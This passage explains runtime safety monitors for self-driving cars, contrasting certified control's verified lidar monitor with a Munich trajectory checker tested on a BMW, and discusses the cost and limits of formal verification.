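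The certified control monitor also blocks an action unless there is evidence of free space, much like the earlier rule that a car may move only if it believes nobody is underneath. A conventional checker allows an action unless it finds an obstacle, so a failed sensor can lead to a collision. Under certified control, the same failure leads to a stop, though it may be an unnecessary one.

The sensors must still be trusted, because a signature shows which device produced a reading but not whether the reading is true. If someone shines false signals into the lidar, it will sign the false readings.

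Jackson and colleagues implemented the lidar monitor on a race car and formally verified it. They also designed certificates for lane following that use camera images, but had not yet verified the monitor for those certificates.

The monitor's size matters because verification takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years.

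The Munich checker has more parts to verify, because it predicts traffic, uses a map and runs a numerical solver. On the BMW drive with the most interventions, the solver failed 14 times, probably because of numerical instability and errors in passing data between programs. Each failure would have caused only an unnecessary intervention, because the checker treats a missing trajectory as a rejection. A faulty trajectory would be more dangerous than a missing one. Engineers could use a small separate program to test the finished trajectory against the occupied space, since checking a path is much easier than finding one. The induction proof covers the method, but not the Python and C++ code that ran in the BMW. In his dissertation, Pek lists a safety layer that meets ASIL D, the car industry's strictest safety level, as possible future work.
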